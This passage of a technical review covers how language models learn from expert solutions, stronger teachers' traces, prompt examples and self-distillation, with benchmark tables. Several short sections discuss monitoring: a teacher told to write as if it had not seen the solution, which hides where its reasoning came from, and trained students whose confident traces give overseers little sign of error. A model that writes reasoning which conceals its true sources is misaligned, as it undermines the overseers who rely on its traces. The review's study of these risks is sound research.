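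Training directly on other tasks again involved trade-offs. On a maze puzzle, DAIL raised Qwen2.5's pass@1 from 13.5% to 20.6% and its pass@128 from 96% to 100%. Reinforcement learning reached a higher pass@1, 43.5%, but a pass@128 of only 48%. On a set of hard healthcare questions, the total score stayed at 0.16, as the model took context into account better but followed instructions less well.

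### Whether the expert's solution was needed

DAIL's gains could come from the expert's ideas, the filled-in steps, or just training a model towards a copy of itself. To separate these effects, researchers would also have to run the method with a teacher that sees no solution, or the solution to a different problem. Mendes and colleagues don't report such a run, but studies of related methods do, and their results give reason for caution.

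In *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (2026), Qwen students learned from a teacher model that scored their attempts. By the end of training, students whose teacher was given a full solution scored only about 0.6 points higher than those whose teacher was given nothing extra, a difference that could be chance. The full solution helped another model, SmolLM3, more, by 2.0 points midway through training. *A Cost That Practice Accuracy Hides* (2026) cites work by Shrestha and Tessier in which training with the solution to a different problem sometimes worked better than training with the right one.

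These findings may not apply to problems the model can't solve, which are the ones DAIL is for. Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, collected 35 problems that an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 had failed in all 12 screening attempts. On new attempts, it solved none of them unaided and 58.6% with the expert's solution in its prompt, so the solution supplied something the model lacked.

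In a blind audit of the model's successful traces on hard problems, a third closely reproduced the supplied solution, and only 45.7% gave a self-contained derivation. Teachers given more information also didn't reliably produce better students. In the setting with the largest gains, where the teacher reasoned at length and the student didn't, 8-billion-parameter students gained 8.6 points more from teachers that saw only the problem. If DAIL's expansions resemble the audited traces, many of them reword the expert's solution without filling in the missing steps.

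The student improved when trained on its own expansions and got worse when trained on the experts' originals, which fits the prediction that learners gain more from steps they explain to themselves. But the two runs also used different losses. When the researchers used ordinary fine-tuning on the expansions, the student did worse on new problems, so having it write the explanations wasn't enough.

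A comparison with another author's explanations doesn't clearly support the prediction either. Mendes and colleagues trained one student with DAIL and another on traces from a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, using the same number of tokens per example. With 512 reasoning tokens, pass@128 was 18% for DAIL and 15% for the Qwen3 traces, but with 4,096 it was 49% for DAIL and 55% for the Qwen3 traces. Self-written traces were a reasonable substitute for the stronger teacher's traces but not an improvement on them. The losses differed here too, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of authorship.

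DAIL's student also never sees the correct version of a skipped step, unlike learners in many of the classroom experiments, and nobody marks its explanations. A program could check the final answers to the AIME problems, but no such check was available for the olympiad proofs.

### Readers and hidden sources

DAIL lengthens solutions by adding justifications, which an overseer might welcome. A person who didn't see why AOM was acute could now read the reason. But Mendes and colleagues didn't ask anyone to read the expanded traces or the ones the trained student later wrote. Extra steps may help a beginner but make the main idea harder for an expert to find, much as line-by-line notes hindered readers who knew Shakespeare well. The researchers also didn't count invalid steps, so the rate of forced derivations before and after training is unknown.

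Faithfulness is a harder problem, because DAIL's training traces hide where their ideas came from. The teacher reads the solution and then writes as though it were discovering the argument, under instructions not to acknowledge the solution. Removing references to the solution hides its role more completely. After training, the student works without a solution, and its traces may well reflect its own reasoning. They may also imitate the style of someone who already knew the answer, and no experiment in the paper distinguishes the two.

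The difference would matter more in the safety uses that Mendes and colleagues propose, such as teaching models to reason in a human-like way about refusals and privacy policies. A reader can reject a forced mathematical derivation by checking the algebra, but has no comparable way to check a fluent justification for refusing a request when the model that wrote it already knew the approved decision.

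## When a stronger teacher's reasoning harms a small student

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) partly blames human authorship for the limits of training on written solutions. It argues that a model that copies human thought can't do better than its examples and won't discover ways of reasoning that people don't use. If human authorship is the cause, traces from a stronger model shouldn't harm a small student, but they should if the cause is any large difference between teacher and student.

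Small models often do badly when trained on stronger models' reasoning traces, so traces can harm a student even when no human wrote them. Differences between the traces and the student's own writing can't fully explain the harm, because some students learn most from text unlike their own. None of the training experiments below included human solutions, so they don't show whether human authorship does additional harm.

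### The learnability gap

Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, fine-tuned ten students, with between 0.5 and 70 billion parameters, on solutions to MATH problems. One set of solutions came from QwQ-32B-Preview, whose long exploratory traces had worked well in the 50-problem experiment. The other came from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which writes short, direct solutions. The researchers kept only problems that both teachers had solved. They then averaged each student's accuracy over five mathematics tests and subtracted:

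$$\Delta_{\text{long}} = P_{\text{long}} - P_{\text{short}}$$

Here *P* is the average after training on long or short traces. A negative result means that the student learned more from the short ones, and the researchers call this pattern in small students the learnability gap. The scores of one small and one large student, in per cent, were as follows:

| Test | Qwen2.5-1.5B, long | Qwen2.5-1.5B, short | Qwen2.5-32B, long | Qwen2.5-32B, short |
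|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 41.6 | 52.3 | 84.8 | 82.3 |
| GSM8K | 63.8 | 71.7 | 94.9 | 94.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 40.0 | 10.0 |
| AMC 2023 | 17.5 | 27.5 | 85.0 | 62.5 |
| OlympiadBench | 12.3 | 19.4 | 60.4 | 47.3 |
| Average | 27.0 | 34.2 | 73.0 | 59.3 |

The gap is −7.1 points for the small student and 13.7 for the large one. The small student's loss is fairly reliable, because it appears on MATH and GSM8K, which have over a thousand problems each. The large student's gain is less certain, because three quarters of it comes from solving 18 more problems on two short contests, AIME and AMC. Still, in both the Qwen and Llama families, the gap was negative for every student with 3 billion parameters or fewer and positive for every student with 7 billion or more.

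The large student in the table learned much more from QwQ's traces than from the short solutions, which it wrote itself. This is evidence against the idea that any difference between teacher and student is harmful.

Teacher size mattered less than the kind of trace. Only the three smallest students did better with solutions from a 3-billion-parameter teacher than with solutions from a 72-billion-parameter one, by 0.8 to 3.5 points. Most of the 3.5-point difference comes from five AMC problems.

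### Prior knowledge and mixed traces

Small students may struggle partly because they have too little knowledge of the subject, as Li, Yue and colleagues suspect. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, a mathematics specialist, had a much smaller long-trace gap than the general model of the same size, and gained more from the large teacher. However, the specialist was also trained on more mathematical text, so the traces may simply be more familiar to it. Small base models had a larger gap than their instruction-tuned versions, perhaps because they also had to learn how to set out an answer.

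Some of the harm occurs when a student repeats the same thoughts until it reaches its length limit and never finishes. In *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025), repetition accounted for over 60% of the wrong answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter student trained on DeepSeek's long traces.

As a remedy, Li, Yue and colleagues mixed one part long traces with four parts short ones. A Qwen student with 3 billion parameters averaged 45.9% after training on the mixture, compared with 40.3% on long traces alone and 43.4% on short ones alone. A Llama student of similar size averaged 35.1% on the mixture, 32.5% on long traces and 33.1% on short ones. Answers averaged about 1,250 tokens after mixed training, 3,385 after long traces and 576 after short ones, and those from mixed training still included some of the trying of alternatives seen in long traces. The one-fifth share of long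 traces gave the Qwen student its best average on these same tests, so its gain is probably somewhat overstated.

Using far more data also seems to let small models learn from long traces. According to The Sequence, an AI newsletter, DeepSeek trained students as small as 1.5 billion parameters on about 800,000 of R1's solutions, using only supervised fine-tuning. That training set was about a hundred times the size of the MATH one. DeepSeek reports that its students outperformed the original instruction-tuned versions.

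### Letting the student veto tokens

Kim, Seo and Lee (2025), in *In Their Own Words*, tried to make a teacher's traces easier for a particular student to learn. Speculative decoding, a method for generating text faster, has a small model propose tokens and a larger one check them. Their Reverse Speculative Decoding swaps the roles:

1. The teacher, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's traces, draws the next token.
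2. The student, Qwen3-0.6B, computes its own probability for that token.
3. If the probability is at least 1%, the token stays.
4. If it is lower, the student draws a token from its own distribution instead.

This rule is far more permissive than the one in DAIL's mixed rollouts, where the teacher rejected tokens below 80%. The student replaced only about one token in 156. The researchers made up to 16 attempts at each of 1,000 hard problems and kept a complete, correct trace for the 180 where they got one. For the other problems, they used only the first 128 tokens of a failed attempt.

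The table gives average accuracy in per cent. The last column shows the average recalculated from the separate test scores without the science questions in GPQA-Diamond.

| Training text for Qwen3-0.6B | Tokens with probability below 1% | All four tests | Three mathematics tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 25.95 | 26.35 |
| R1's traces | 6.70% | 20.64 | 23.22 |
| The 7B teacher's traces | 2.98% | 20.34 | 23.02 |
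| Student proposes, teacher vetoes | 0.72% | 20.88 | 26.45 |
| The student's own traces | 0.00% | 25.80 | 27.08 |
| Teacher proposes, student vetoes below 0.3% | 2.02% | 24.45 | 24.91 |
| Teacher proposes, student vetoes below 1% | 0.09% | 27.21 | 27.36 |

Here the stronger teachers' traces left the student worse than before training. More than half of the decline from R1's traces came from GPQA-Diamond, where guessing gives 25%. The student's score there fell from 24.75% before training to 12.88% after. A score that far below chance suggests that the student often failed to give an answer, rather than that it lost scientific knowledge.

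On mathematics alone, R1's traces still lowered the student's score by about three points, and scores tended to fall as the share of improbable tokens rose. The vetoed traces led to scores only 0.3 points higher than the student's own traces did, so the veto prevented the harm but added little improvement.

Kim and colleagues also compared pairs of traces for the same problems and found that the vetoed versions were similar to R1's in logic and complexity. If that holds generally, the veto mostly changed the wording and the choice of path, and the harm from R1's traces didn't come from steps that were too large.

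Five of the six other models got worse after training on traces that Qwen3-0.6B had filtered. Qwen3-1.7B, for example, fell from 39.29% to 34.84%, but rose to 41.80% when it did the filtering itself. The exception, Phi-4-Mini, improved from 18.66% to 21.48%. Kim and colleagues conclude that the obstacle isn't a mental load common to all reasoners, because a step that is natural for one model may be hard for another to follow. Training on self-filtered traces didn't always help much, either. Llama-3.2-1B gained only 0.09 points.

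*Hint Tuning* (2026) also supports training on familiar text. Training a model on its own traces gave markedly better results than training it on R1's. The paper attributes the difference to the stronger model's notation, level of abstraction and step size, which the student has to adapt to while also learning to solve harder problems.

### Two strong teachers on the same problems

Familiarity does not explain the result of a larger comparison. In *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, Li, Xi and colleagues (2026) collected solutions to about 500,000 mathematics problems from two strong teachers, DeepSeek-R1-0528 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. They kept only traces with correct final answers and trained four base models on each teacher's set. The table gives average accuracy on five tests.

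| Student | Trained on R1 | Trained on gpt-oss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.5% | 54.6% | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.4% | 62.7% | 5.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.5% | 76.3% | 4.8 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 29.5% | 50.5% | 21.0 |

Every student learned more from gpt-oss despite fitting R1's traces better. The training loss settled at 0.2 to 0.3 for R1 and around 0.6 for gpt-oss. R1's average is low partly because its traces contain more routine text, such as simple sums, which students soon predict almost perfectly. On words that mark a turn in the reasoning, such as "perhaps" or "thus", the losses were much closer, at 1.53 and 1.78. The average loss over all tokens can therefore be a poor measure of how well a student has learned the few that matter most.

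The researchers had another model label each reasoning step. About 33% of R1's steps proposed a new idea, compared with 23% for gpt-oss, and R1 was more likely to propose two ideas in a row before working out either. Students learned to do the same and sometimes returned to ideas they had already abandoned.

Two interventions support this explanation. Deleting a random tenth of the steps harmed gpt-oss's traces more than R1's, which suggests that more of R1's steps were redundant. The researchers also sorted R1's traces by how many of their steps contained words such as "alternatively". Training on the half with the fewest such steps raised Qwen3-8B's average from 57.4% to 59.6%, while training on the other half lowered it to 56.2%. Length wasn't the problem, since removing the longest fifth of the traces lowered the average to 54.5%.

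The filtered set closed less than half of the gap to gpt-oss, so branching accounts for only part of the difference between the teachers. Some exploration also helps, since removing every exploratory step from QwQ's traces made students worse in an earlier experiment. Perhaps students benefit from seeing an idea tried and checked, but not from a string of ideas that the teacher never follows up.

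The difference was nearly the same for Qwen models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, so the problem isn't confined to small students. The weakest student lost by far the most from R1's traces, but it was also the only Llama model in the comparison, so the cause could be its model family rather than its ability.

### Worked examples in the prompt

A worked example in a prompt resembles a classroom example more than a training trace does, because the model can consult it while solving a new problem. *From Harm to Help* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek tests R1 without such examples because they may lower its accuracy, and that OpenAI gives similar advice for its own reasoning models.

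Researchers tested whether better examples would help by giving five reasoning models R1's traces for problems similar to the test question. Accuracy fell for every model. On the 2025 AIME, one example lowered accuracy by roughly 6% to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. Two of the models had been trained on R1's traces, so unfamiliar style is an unlikely cause.

Wang, Liang and colleagues blame copying and a failure to adapt the example's method. In one problem, no chosen chair could have chosen chairs on both sides, which rules out three in a row. The example did not allow even two chosen chairs side by side, and the model carried over that stricter rule. Another of their illustrations is less convincing. They fault a model for copying the idea that two groups of the digits 1 to 8 should each add up to 18, but if an eight-digit number uses each of those digits once, divisibility by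 11 requires those sums.

The examples did contain useful information. Models were more accurate than they were without examples when they first compared the example problem with the new one, extracted the strategy, and then solved the new problem without seeing the example. A 7-billion-parameter model that also revised its reasoning gained 12 points on the AIME over its score without examples. *RAG over Thinking Traces Can Improve Reasoning Tasks* (2026) similarly found that adding raw traces to the prompt gave four smaller models mixed results, while restructured traces improved their accuracy on MATH by 6.8 to 13.6 points.

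In *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough*, Ge, Liu and colleagues (2025) found instead that examples usually help reasoning models. One example raised a 32-billion-parameter student of R1 from 10% to 56.7% on the 2024 AIME. However, the scores they report without examples are suspiciously low. The 14-billion-parameter version scored 6.7% on this contest, compared with 70.6% in *Hint Tuning*. Without examples, the 32-billion-parameter model also stopped to reconsider an average of 414 times per problem, so the example may mainly have broken a loop caused by the bare prompt and by always choosing the most probable token.

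*Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to reproducing a reversal that depends on the learner's level. It compares a mathematics specialist, Mathstral, with two general models on GSM8K. The table shows accuracy in per cent. For prompts with examples, it shows the best result across several numbers of examples.

| Prompt | Mathstral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
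|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 83.8 | 88.6 | 67.3 |
| Problem and "Let's think step by step" | 86.1 | 90.9 | 81.4 |
| Human-written examples | 74.2 | 87.6 | 80.3 |
| The model's own examples | 83.6 | 89.6 | 77.7 |

Human-written examples helped Llama, the weakest model, and hurt Mathstral badly. Mathstral's own examples did almost no harm, so imitating the human style seems to have hurt it, rather than having examples. The human examples probably helped Llama mainly by getting it to reason before answering, since the phrase "Let's think step by step" helped it slightly more. In one case, without any prompting, Llama gave a wrong answer first and then reasoned towards it. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) likewise found that strong models mostly learn the expected answer format from examples, though examples may still help weaker models.

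### The first classroom prediction

The expertise reversal effect in human learners suggests that detailed traces should help weak models most and may hold strong ones back. In the training experiments by Li, Yue and colleagues, the best kind of trace depended on the student's level, and knowledge of the subject seemed to matter as well as size. But large students benefited from long traces while small ones did better without them, which is the opposite of the human pattern if a longer trace counts as more support.

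A worked example, however, spares a beginner the search for a method, while QwQ's long traces include that search, wrong turns and all, so they aren't simply more detailed worked examples. If support means sparing the student that search, the short solutions gave more of it, and the small students did best with them, as human beginners would. But this reading, like some uses of cognitive load theory, relies on a definition of support chosen after the results were known.

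The prompting results point in the same direction as the human results even without that reinterpretation, since the same examples helped Llama and hurt Mathstral. But they only weakly support the prediction, because a five-word instruction that contained no explanation helped Llama at least as much.

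## Traces a model writes while it can see the answer

Most of the teachers discussed so far were different models from their students, so a difference in size, style or training history could explain the harm. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used the same model as teacher and student, and the only difference was a correct solution in the teacher's prompt. Fine-tuning the model on traces it wrote with the solution in view cut its accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 54.79% to 20.21%, although every trace ended in the right answer.

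### One model in two roles

In self-distillation, a model learns from a copy of itself that has extra information. The copy can write traces for the student to imitate, as in STaR's retry. In the on-policy version, the student writes a trace *y* without help. At each position, the teacher then computes what it would have written next, given the extra context *c*. Training minimises this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\Big\|\, \mathrm{stopgrad}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, c, y_{<t})\big)\Big)$$

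The divergence is the one in DAIL's loss, and the stopgrad term holds the teacher's side fixed, so that only the student moves.

Suppose that after a line of algebra, the student writes "Wait" with probability 0.3 and "So" with probability 0.7. The teacher, which has the solution, gives them probabilities of 0.02 and 0.98. The divergence is about 0.58, and training reduces it by making "Wait" less likely. This happens even if the algebra needed checking, because the loss doesn't depend on whether the student's answer is right.

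### How much the extra context gives away

Kim, Luo and colleagues define how much a context reveals about an ideal correct response, *y\**, as the uncertainty it removes:

$$I(y^*; c \mid x) = H(y^* \mid x) - H(y^* \mid x, c)$$

*H* is entropy, which can be measured in bits. If eight responses seem equally likely, the entropy is 3 bits. A hint that rules out four of them leaves 2 bits, so it carries 1 bit of information. A solution that leaves only one response carries all 3 bits.

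The researchers used this quantity to rank four kinds of context, but didn't calculate it for real solutions. Their model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was distilled from R1 and writes long reasoning before a short final explanation. They chose 100 problems that it solved in one to four of eight attempts. The solution they showed it was an earlier correct response, including the thinking. They then counted ten words that often signal uncertainty: "wait", "hmm", "perhaps", "maybe", "actually", "alternatively", "seems", "might", "likely" and "check". The last column below shows their counts of these words divided by the response lengths.

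| What the model could see besides the problem | Accuracy | Average tokens | Uncertainty words | Per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| The solution's final explanation only | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| A response written with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
| The full solution, including its thinking | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

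When the model could see the full solution, it used about a twentieth as many uncertainty words. Much of that drop comes from the text being shorter, since these words' share of the tokens fell only to a third of what it had been. The theory also didn't predict the order of the two middle rows. A partial or rewritten solution can't reveal more than the full one, but the formula doesn't rank the two against each other.

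The second row is the most relevant to solutions written by people, because a human expert's write-up resembles the final explanation, which averaged 640 tokens, more than it resembles 13,000 tokens of thinking. When the model could see that explanation, it still wrote at length and expressed nearly as much doubt as before. Human solutions may therefore suppress less doubt than the full traces did in this experiment.

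One pair of printed traces counts the ways to place eight rooks on same-coloured squares of a 9-by-9 board, with no two in the same row or column. The unguided trace raises inclusion–exclusion and recursion as possible methods before splitting the squares of each colour into two blocks. It calculates 40,320, identifies this as 8!, and keeps the total without finding a reason for the coincidence. The guided trace uses the two-block split from the start and reaches the same total.

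### Correct traces that made the model worse

The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 800 correct traces of one kind or the other. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Training text | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH-500 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.79 | 37.92 | 89.06 | 92.19 | 68.5 |
| Unguided traces | 51.04 | 40.00 | 87.66 | 90.93 | 67.4 |
| Solution-guided traces | 20.21 | 12.71 | 57.03 | 65.52 | 38.9 |

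Training on the unguided traces did little harm. Three scores fell slightly and one rose, and Qwen3-0.6B had also barely changed after training on its own traces. The unguided traces didn't help either, which makes sense if the model already gave them high probability. Training on self-generated text is therefore not harmful in itself, and neither is keeping only the traces with correct answers.

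The guided traces were also self-generated, but they were out of distribution for the student. The same weights had written them with the solution in the prompt, which made such direct writing likely, and the student did not have the solution. When the researchers compared student and teacher token by token, the two diverged more than average on the uncertainty words, from 1.9 times the average for one form of "Wait" to 6.8 times for one form of "Hmm".

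This experiment can't show that the missing doubt caused the damage. The guided traces were also about 2,000 tokens long, compared with 12,000 for the unguided ones, and each was close to a summary of the solution in the prompt. Training on summaries of QwQ's traces had also lowered accuracy in earlier experiments. The damage may have come as much from learning to stop early, or from training on traces without search, as from the missing doubt.

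### Reinforcement learning with and without an informed teacher

Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO) implements the on-policy version. Kim, Luo and colleagues compared it with group-based reinforcement learning that rewards only final answers, using about 14,000 mathematics problems. Group-based reinforcement learning raised the R1 student's accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 54.7% to 56.0%, while SDPO cut it by about 40% of its starting value. Accuracy still fell, but by less, when the teacher could see only the final explanation.

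The loss was 12.1% of the starting value for Qwen3-8B and 45.9% for the smaller Qwen3-1.7B. Updating the teacher along with the student made the results worse, probably because a more confident student then became a more confident teacher.

The researchers also asked the teacher to solve each problem from scratch and include as much uncertainty as possible. Its traces grew from 1,873 to 3,098 tokens, and the number of uncertainty words rose from 8.8 to 31.4, but both remained far below the unguided level. A student trained with this prompt did slightly better but still lost much of its accuracy.

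To test whether expressing less doubt contributed to the fall in accuracy, the team ran ordinary reinforcement learning again and penalised the ten uncertainty words, even in correct attempts. Responses became shorter and accuracy fell, though less than under SDPO. This is their best causal evidence, but "check" and "alternatively" often begin an action as well as expressing doubt, so the penalty may have removed useful checks and changes of method. Penalising ten equally common words unrelated to doubt would show how much any such penalty lowers accuracy.

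### Why chemistry improved

The paper that introduced SDPO had reported the opposite in chemistry, where SDPO beat ordinary reinforcement learning with much shorter answers. Kim, Luo and colleagues attribute the difference to task coverage, the range of problems a model has to handle. The chemistry set has 2,400 questions of only six types, such as balancing reactions and calculating molecular weights, and a tenth of the questions are used for testing. SDPO had also done well on a set of 131 programming problems, but the same problems were used for training and testing. The mathematics tests, by contrast, contained new problems of many kinds.

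They tested this idea by training Qwen3-8B, with its thinking mode off, on 1, 8, 64, 128 or 512 mathematics problems. With up to 128 problems, SDPO quickly reached high scores on the training problems and made responses up to eight times shorter. With 512, it scored lower than ordinary reinforcement learning even on the training problems.

On new problems, however, SDPO did the most damage when the training set was smallest, so narrow coverage hid the damage without preventing it. The chemistry students may also have become worse at other kinds of chemistry question, but the test covered only the same six types and could not show this. The experiment varied the number of mathematics problems, so it supports the explanation but does not test it in chemistry.

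### Removing doubt without showing a solution

In the companion paper *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026), the team told each model to proceed without expressing uncertainty but did not give it the solution. They collected 800 correct traces and fine-tuned the same model on them. The table shows how many of the thirty problems on the 2024 AIME each model solved.

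| Model | Solved before training | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 5 | 1 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 5 | 3 |
| R1's 7B student | 15 | 9 |
| R1's 32B student | 24 | 13 |

All five models got worse, so this kind of harm can occur without a solution in the prompt. The size of the drops is less reliable. Qwen2.5-7B solved only two fewer problems after training. Before training, the 32B model solved 24 problems with random sampling but only 15 when it always chose the most probable token, and the team used that second setting for other fine-tuned models. If they used it here too, the 32B model's drop from training was two problems instead of 11.

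The instruction also told models to "proceed directly", which may have removed changes of approach as well as doubt from the traces. The 800 problems were limited to those a model could solve under that instruction, so they were probably easier than average.

In another of the paper's experiments, the researchers cut off failed attempts by two Qwen3 base models, inserted an expression of doubt such as "Wait, is that correct?" and let the model continue. About 15% of the failed attempts then reached the right answer, although the phrase didn't identify any error. When the researchers cut an attempt off near its end and resumed it without a phrase, it almost never reached the right answer.

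### Whether counting words measures doubt

Much of this evidence rests on word counts. The same pattern appeared when Kim, Luo and colleagues had GPT-5.4 count every expression of uncertainty, which supports those counts. Responses averaged 21.4 such expressions before training, 24.4 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 9.2 after SDPO. These averages are far below the about 180 listed words that the R1 student typically wrote per response, so many of the listed words probably don't express doubt.

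In later studies, accuracy did not rise and fall with the number of uncertainty words. Shen, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Purified OPSD*, trained the same R1 student with a similar method, and its total rose from 71,000 to 115,000. "Wait" accounted for almost the whole increase, which suggests repetition. For Qwen3-8B, the total fell from 73,000 to 40,000. The best average scores during training changed little, falling from 38.7% to 38.2% for the R1 student and rising from 61.8% to 62.3% for Qwen. *Teach Yourself Where to Look* (2026) also reports that Qwen3-4B used more uncertainty words as its responses grew longer and its accuracy fell.

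Length can also distort word counts. Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, found that all five reasoning models they trained on mathematics with full solutions lost accuracy, by 0.8 to 6.4 percentage points. Per 1,000 tokens, words that signal backtracking fell only from 6.45 to 6.29, and words that signal checking from 1.63 to 1.35. Such small changes could matter if they came at critical points, but the researchers say they have not established a cause.

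A model that writes "wait" may already have settled on its answer. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) compared sentences from before and after the point at which a model settled on its answer, and found that words such as "wait" and "but" were about equally common in both.

Models can also express doubt in words outside the list. In the companion paper, blocking nine of the words during generation reduced accuracy by around 10%, but models sometimes wrote "hold on" or "it's possible that" instead. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025) reports that blocking similar words shortened reasoning while keeping performance acceptable. *Tailoring Teaching to Aptitude* (2026) reports that training a student to move away from the informed teacher restored the student's uncertainty words but introduced errors into individual steps.

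A sudden change in one model's count is therefore a reason to look at its traces, but a high or stable count doesn't show that the model is checking its own work. Token entropy, a measure of how unsure a model is about its next token, has a similar limitation. It fell from 0.378 to 0.248 in the R1 student's responses under SDPO, so the model wasn't only expressing less doubt but was also less unsure of its next token. But in the companion paper, entropy fell at similar rates in correct and incorrect solutions, so confidence about the next token is weak evidence of confidence in the answer.

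### Confidence without grounds

A developer comparing the two sets of 800 traces would have had good reasons to prefer the guided set, even though it was the harmful one. Both sets contained only correct answers, and the guided traces were shorter and had fewer digressions. The model was justified in writing them confidently because the solution was in its prompt. The student learned to write in the same way without having the solution.

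One of the printed examples shows what an overseer might then have to read. The problem is to count the ways to fill a grid of two rows and three columns with digits so that the numbers formed by the rows add up to 999 and those formed by the columns add up to 99. The student trained with SDPO correctly found that each column's two digits must add up to 9 and that the top row's digits must add up to 8. It then counted ten possibilities for each column without applying the condition on the top row, and answered 1,000 instead of 45.

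The trace includes a check that the example grid in the question satisfies the conditions, but this check can't reveal that the count includes hundreds of grids that don't. Every step before the count is right, and the tone doesn't change when the reasoning goes wrong.

Hesitation is a weak sign of error. In the four reasoning models the companion paper examined, only about 24% of the doubts expressed without a visible contradiction came when the model was on a wrong path. But traces without hesitation give an overseer even less evidence of errors. Researchers could measure this loss by comparing the doubt in a model's right and wrong answers before and after training.

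The informed teacher can also discourage justified doubt. Kaur and colleagues used a teacher that had the answer to score a student's failed attempt at a geometry problem. Where the student wrote "But wait", the teacher gave "wait" less than a hundredth of the probability the student gave it, so training would have made the student less likely to stop and reconsider.

The teacher may not notice the error. Qiu and Agarwal showed Qwen3 models partial solutions containing a verified mistake and asked whether the work was correct so far. Even with the full solution in view, the models flagged only 13.0% to 25.5% of the flawed attempts, and two of the three model sizes flagged fewer than they had without it. Some of the failures were answers that a program couldn't read, but the result suggests that overseers may not help a small monitor by giving it a reference solution.

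### Changing what the teacher sees

Showing the teacher the solution seems to cause more of the damage than the training method does. In experiments by Kaur and colleagues, Qwen3-1.7B averaged 37.2% on three contests before training. Learning from an 8-billion-parameter teacher raised its average to 39.2%. The average after training was only 35.0% when that teacher's prompt included a solution, and 30.8% when the teacher given the solution was a copy of the student.

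The trained models matched or beat the original models with limits of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, but only matched them or did worse with limits of 32,000 or more. DAIL's efficiency gains came from tests with similarly short limits, so they may not carry over to full-length reasoning.

Showing the teacher only the final answer did less harm than showing it the full solution. This conflicts with the ranking by Robert and Qader, who consider the final answer the riskiest information to give a teacher because the student can't reconstruct it. They say their ranking is only partly supported, and one of the comparisons behind it used a stronger model as the teacher.

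A teacher may not need the full solution even to solve the problem. In *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher*, a model solved 76.4% of cases at least once in eight attempts without help, 95.9% with the full solution and 99.4% with only a plan of the solution. *Is More Privileged Information Better?* (2026) replaces the full solution in the teacher's prompt with structured guidance, and *E²-OPSD* (2026) replaces it with a similar solved problem. *E²-OPSD* reports gains of up to 4.3 points over standard self-distillation.

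Shen and colleagues keep the solution but try to cancel its influence on style. Their student learns from this target for each possible next token *v*:

$$P(v) \propto P_0(v) \left(\frac{\pi_{\text{problem + solution}}(v)}{\pi_{\text{solution only}}(v)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

P₀ is the original model's probability when it sees only the problem, and β, which they usually set to 1, controls the strength of the correction. The two probabilities in the fraction come from the same model with different prompts. If the solution alone makes "Wait" just as unlikely as the problem and solution together do, the fraction is 1, and "Wait" keeps roughly its original probability in the target.

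In their tests, this method raised the average score of each of the four reasoning models by 1.5 to 4.2 points, but they chose each run's checkpoint by its score on the test problems. Qiu and Agarwal tested the method independently, at a fixed point in training. It raised Qwen3 models' scores by 0.74 to 1.86 points, while the standard method lowered them by 1.92 to 3.57 points.

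## Withdrawing partial solutions during reinforcement learning

A model can also use a reference solution without learning to imitate it. The prompt contains the problem and the start of the solution, the model writes the rest, and reinforcement learning rewards a correct final answer. As training goes on, the given part gets shorter and the model has to write more of the solution. This corresponds to backward fading in the classroom, because the end of the solution disappears first.

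In four recent studies, models trained with partial solutions as hints scored about 1 to 7 points higher on mathematics problems without hints than models trained by reinforcement learning alone. Reducing the hints usually worked better than keeping them. Almost no studies have tested whether withdrawing hints gradually works better than withdrawing them suddenly.

### One problem through the schedule

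A puzzle from *Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the method. A farmer keeps chickens, rabbits and geese. At night the geese stand on one foot and the chickens hide their heads, yet the number of feet on the ground minus the number of visible heads is the same as by day. By day there are 56 feet. How many heads are visible at night? The solution takes four steps and uses C, R and G for the numbers of chickens, rabbits and geese.

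1. Feet minus heads is C + 3R + G by day and 2C + 3R at night.
2. These are equal, so G = C.
3. By day 2C + 4R + 2G = 56, so C + R = 14.
4. At night the heads in view are R + G = R + C = 14.

Suppose a model gets each of steps 1, 3 and 4 right 80% of the time, but finds step 2 only 2% of the time. The last column gives the chance that eight attempts include both successes and failures, which group-based reinforcement learning needs.

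| Opening in the prompt | Steps the model writes | One attempt succeeds | Eight attempts are mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps 1 to 3 | 4 | 80% | 83% |
| Steps 1 and 2 | 3 and 4 | 64% | 97% |
| Step 1 | 2, 3 and 4 | 1.3% | 10% |
| None | All four | 1.0% | 8% |

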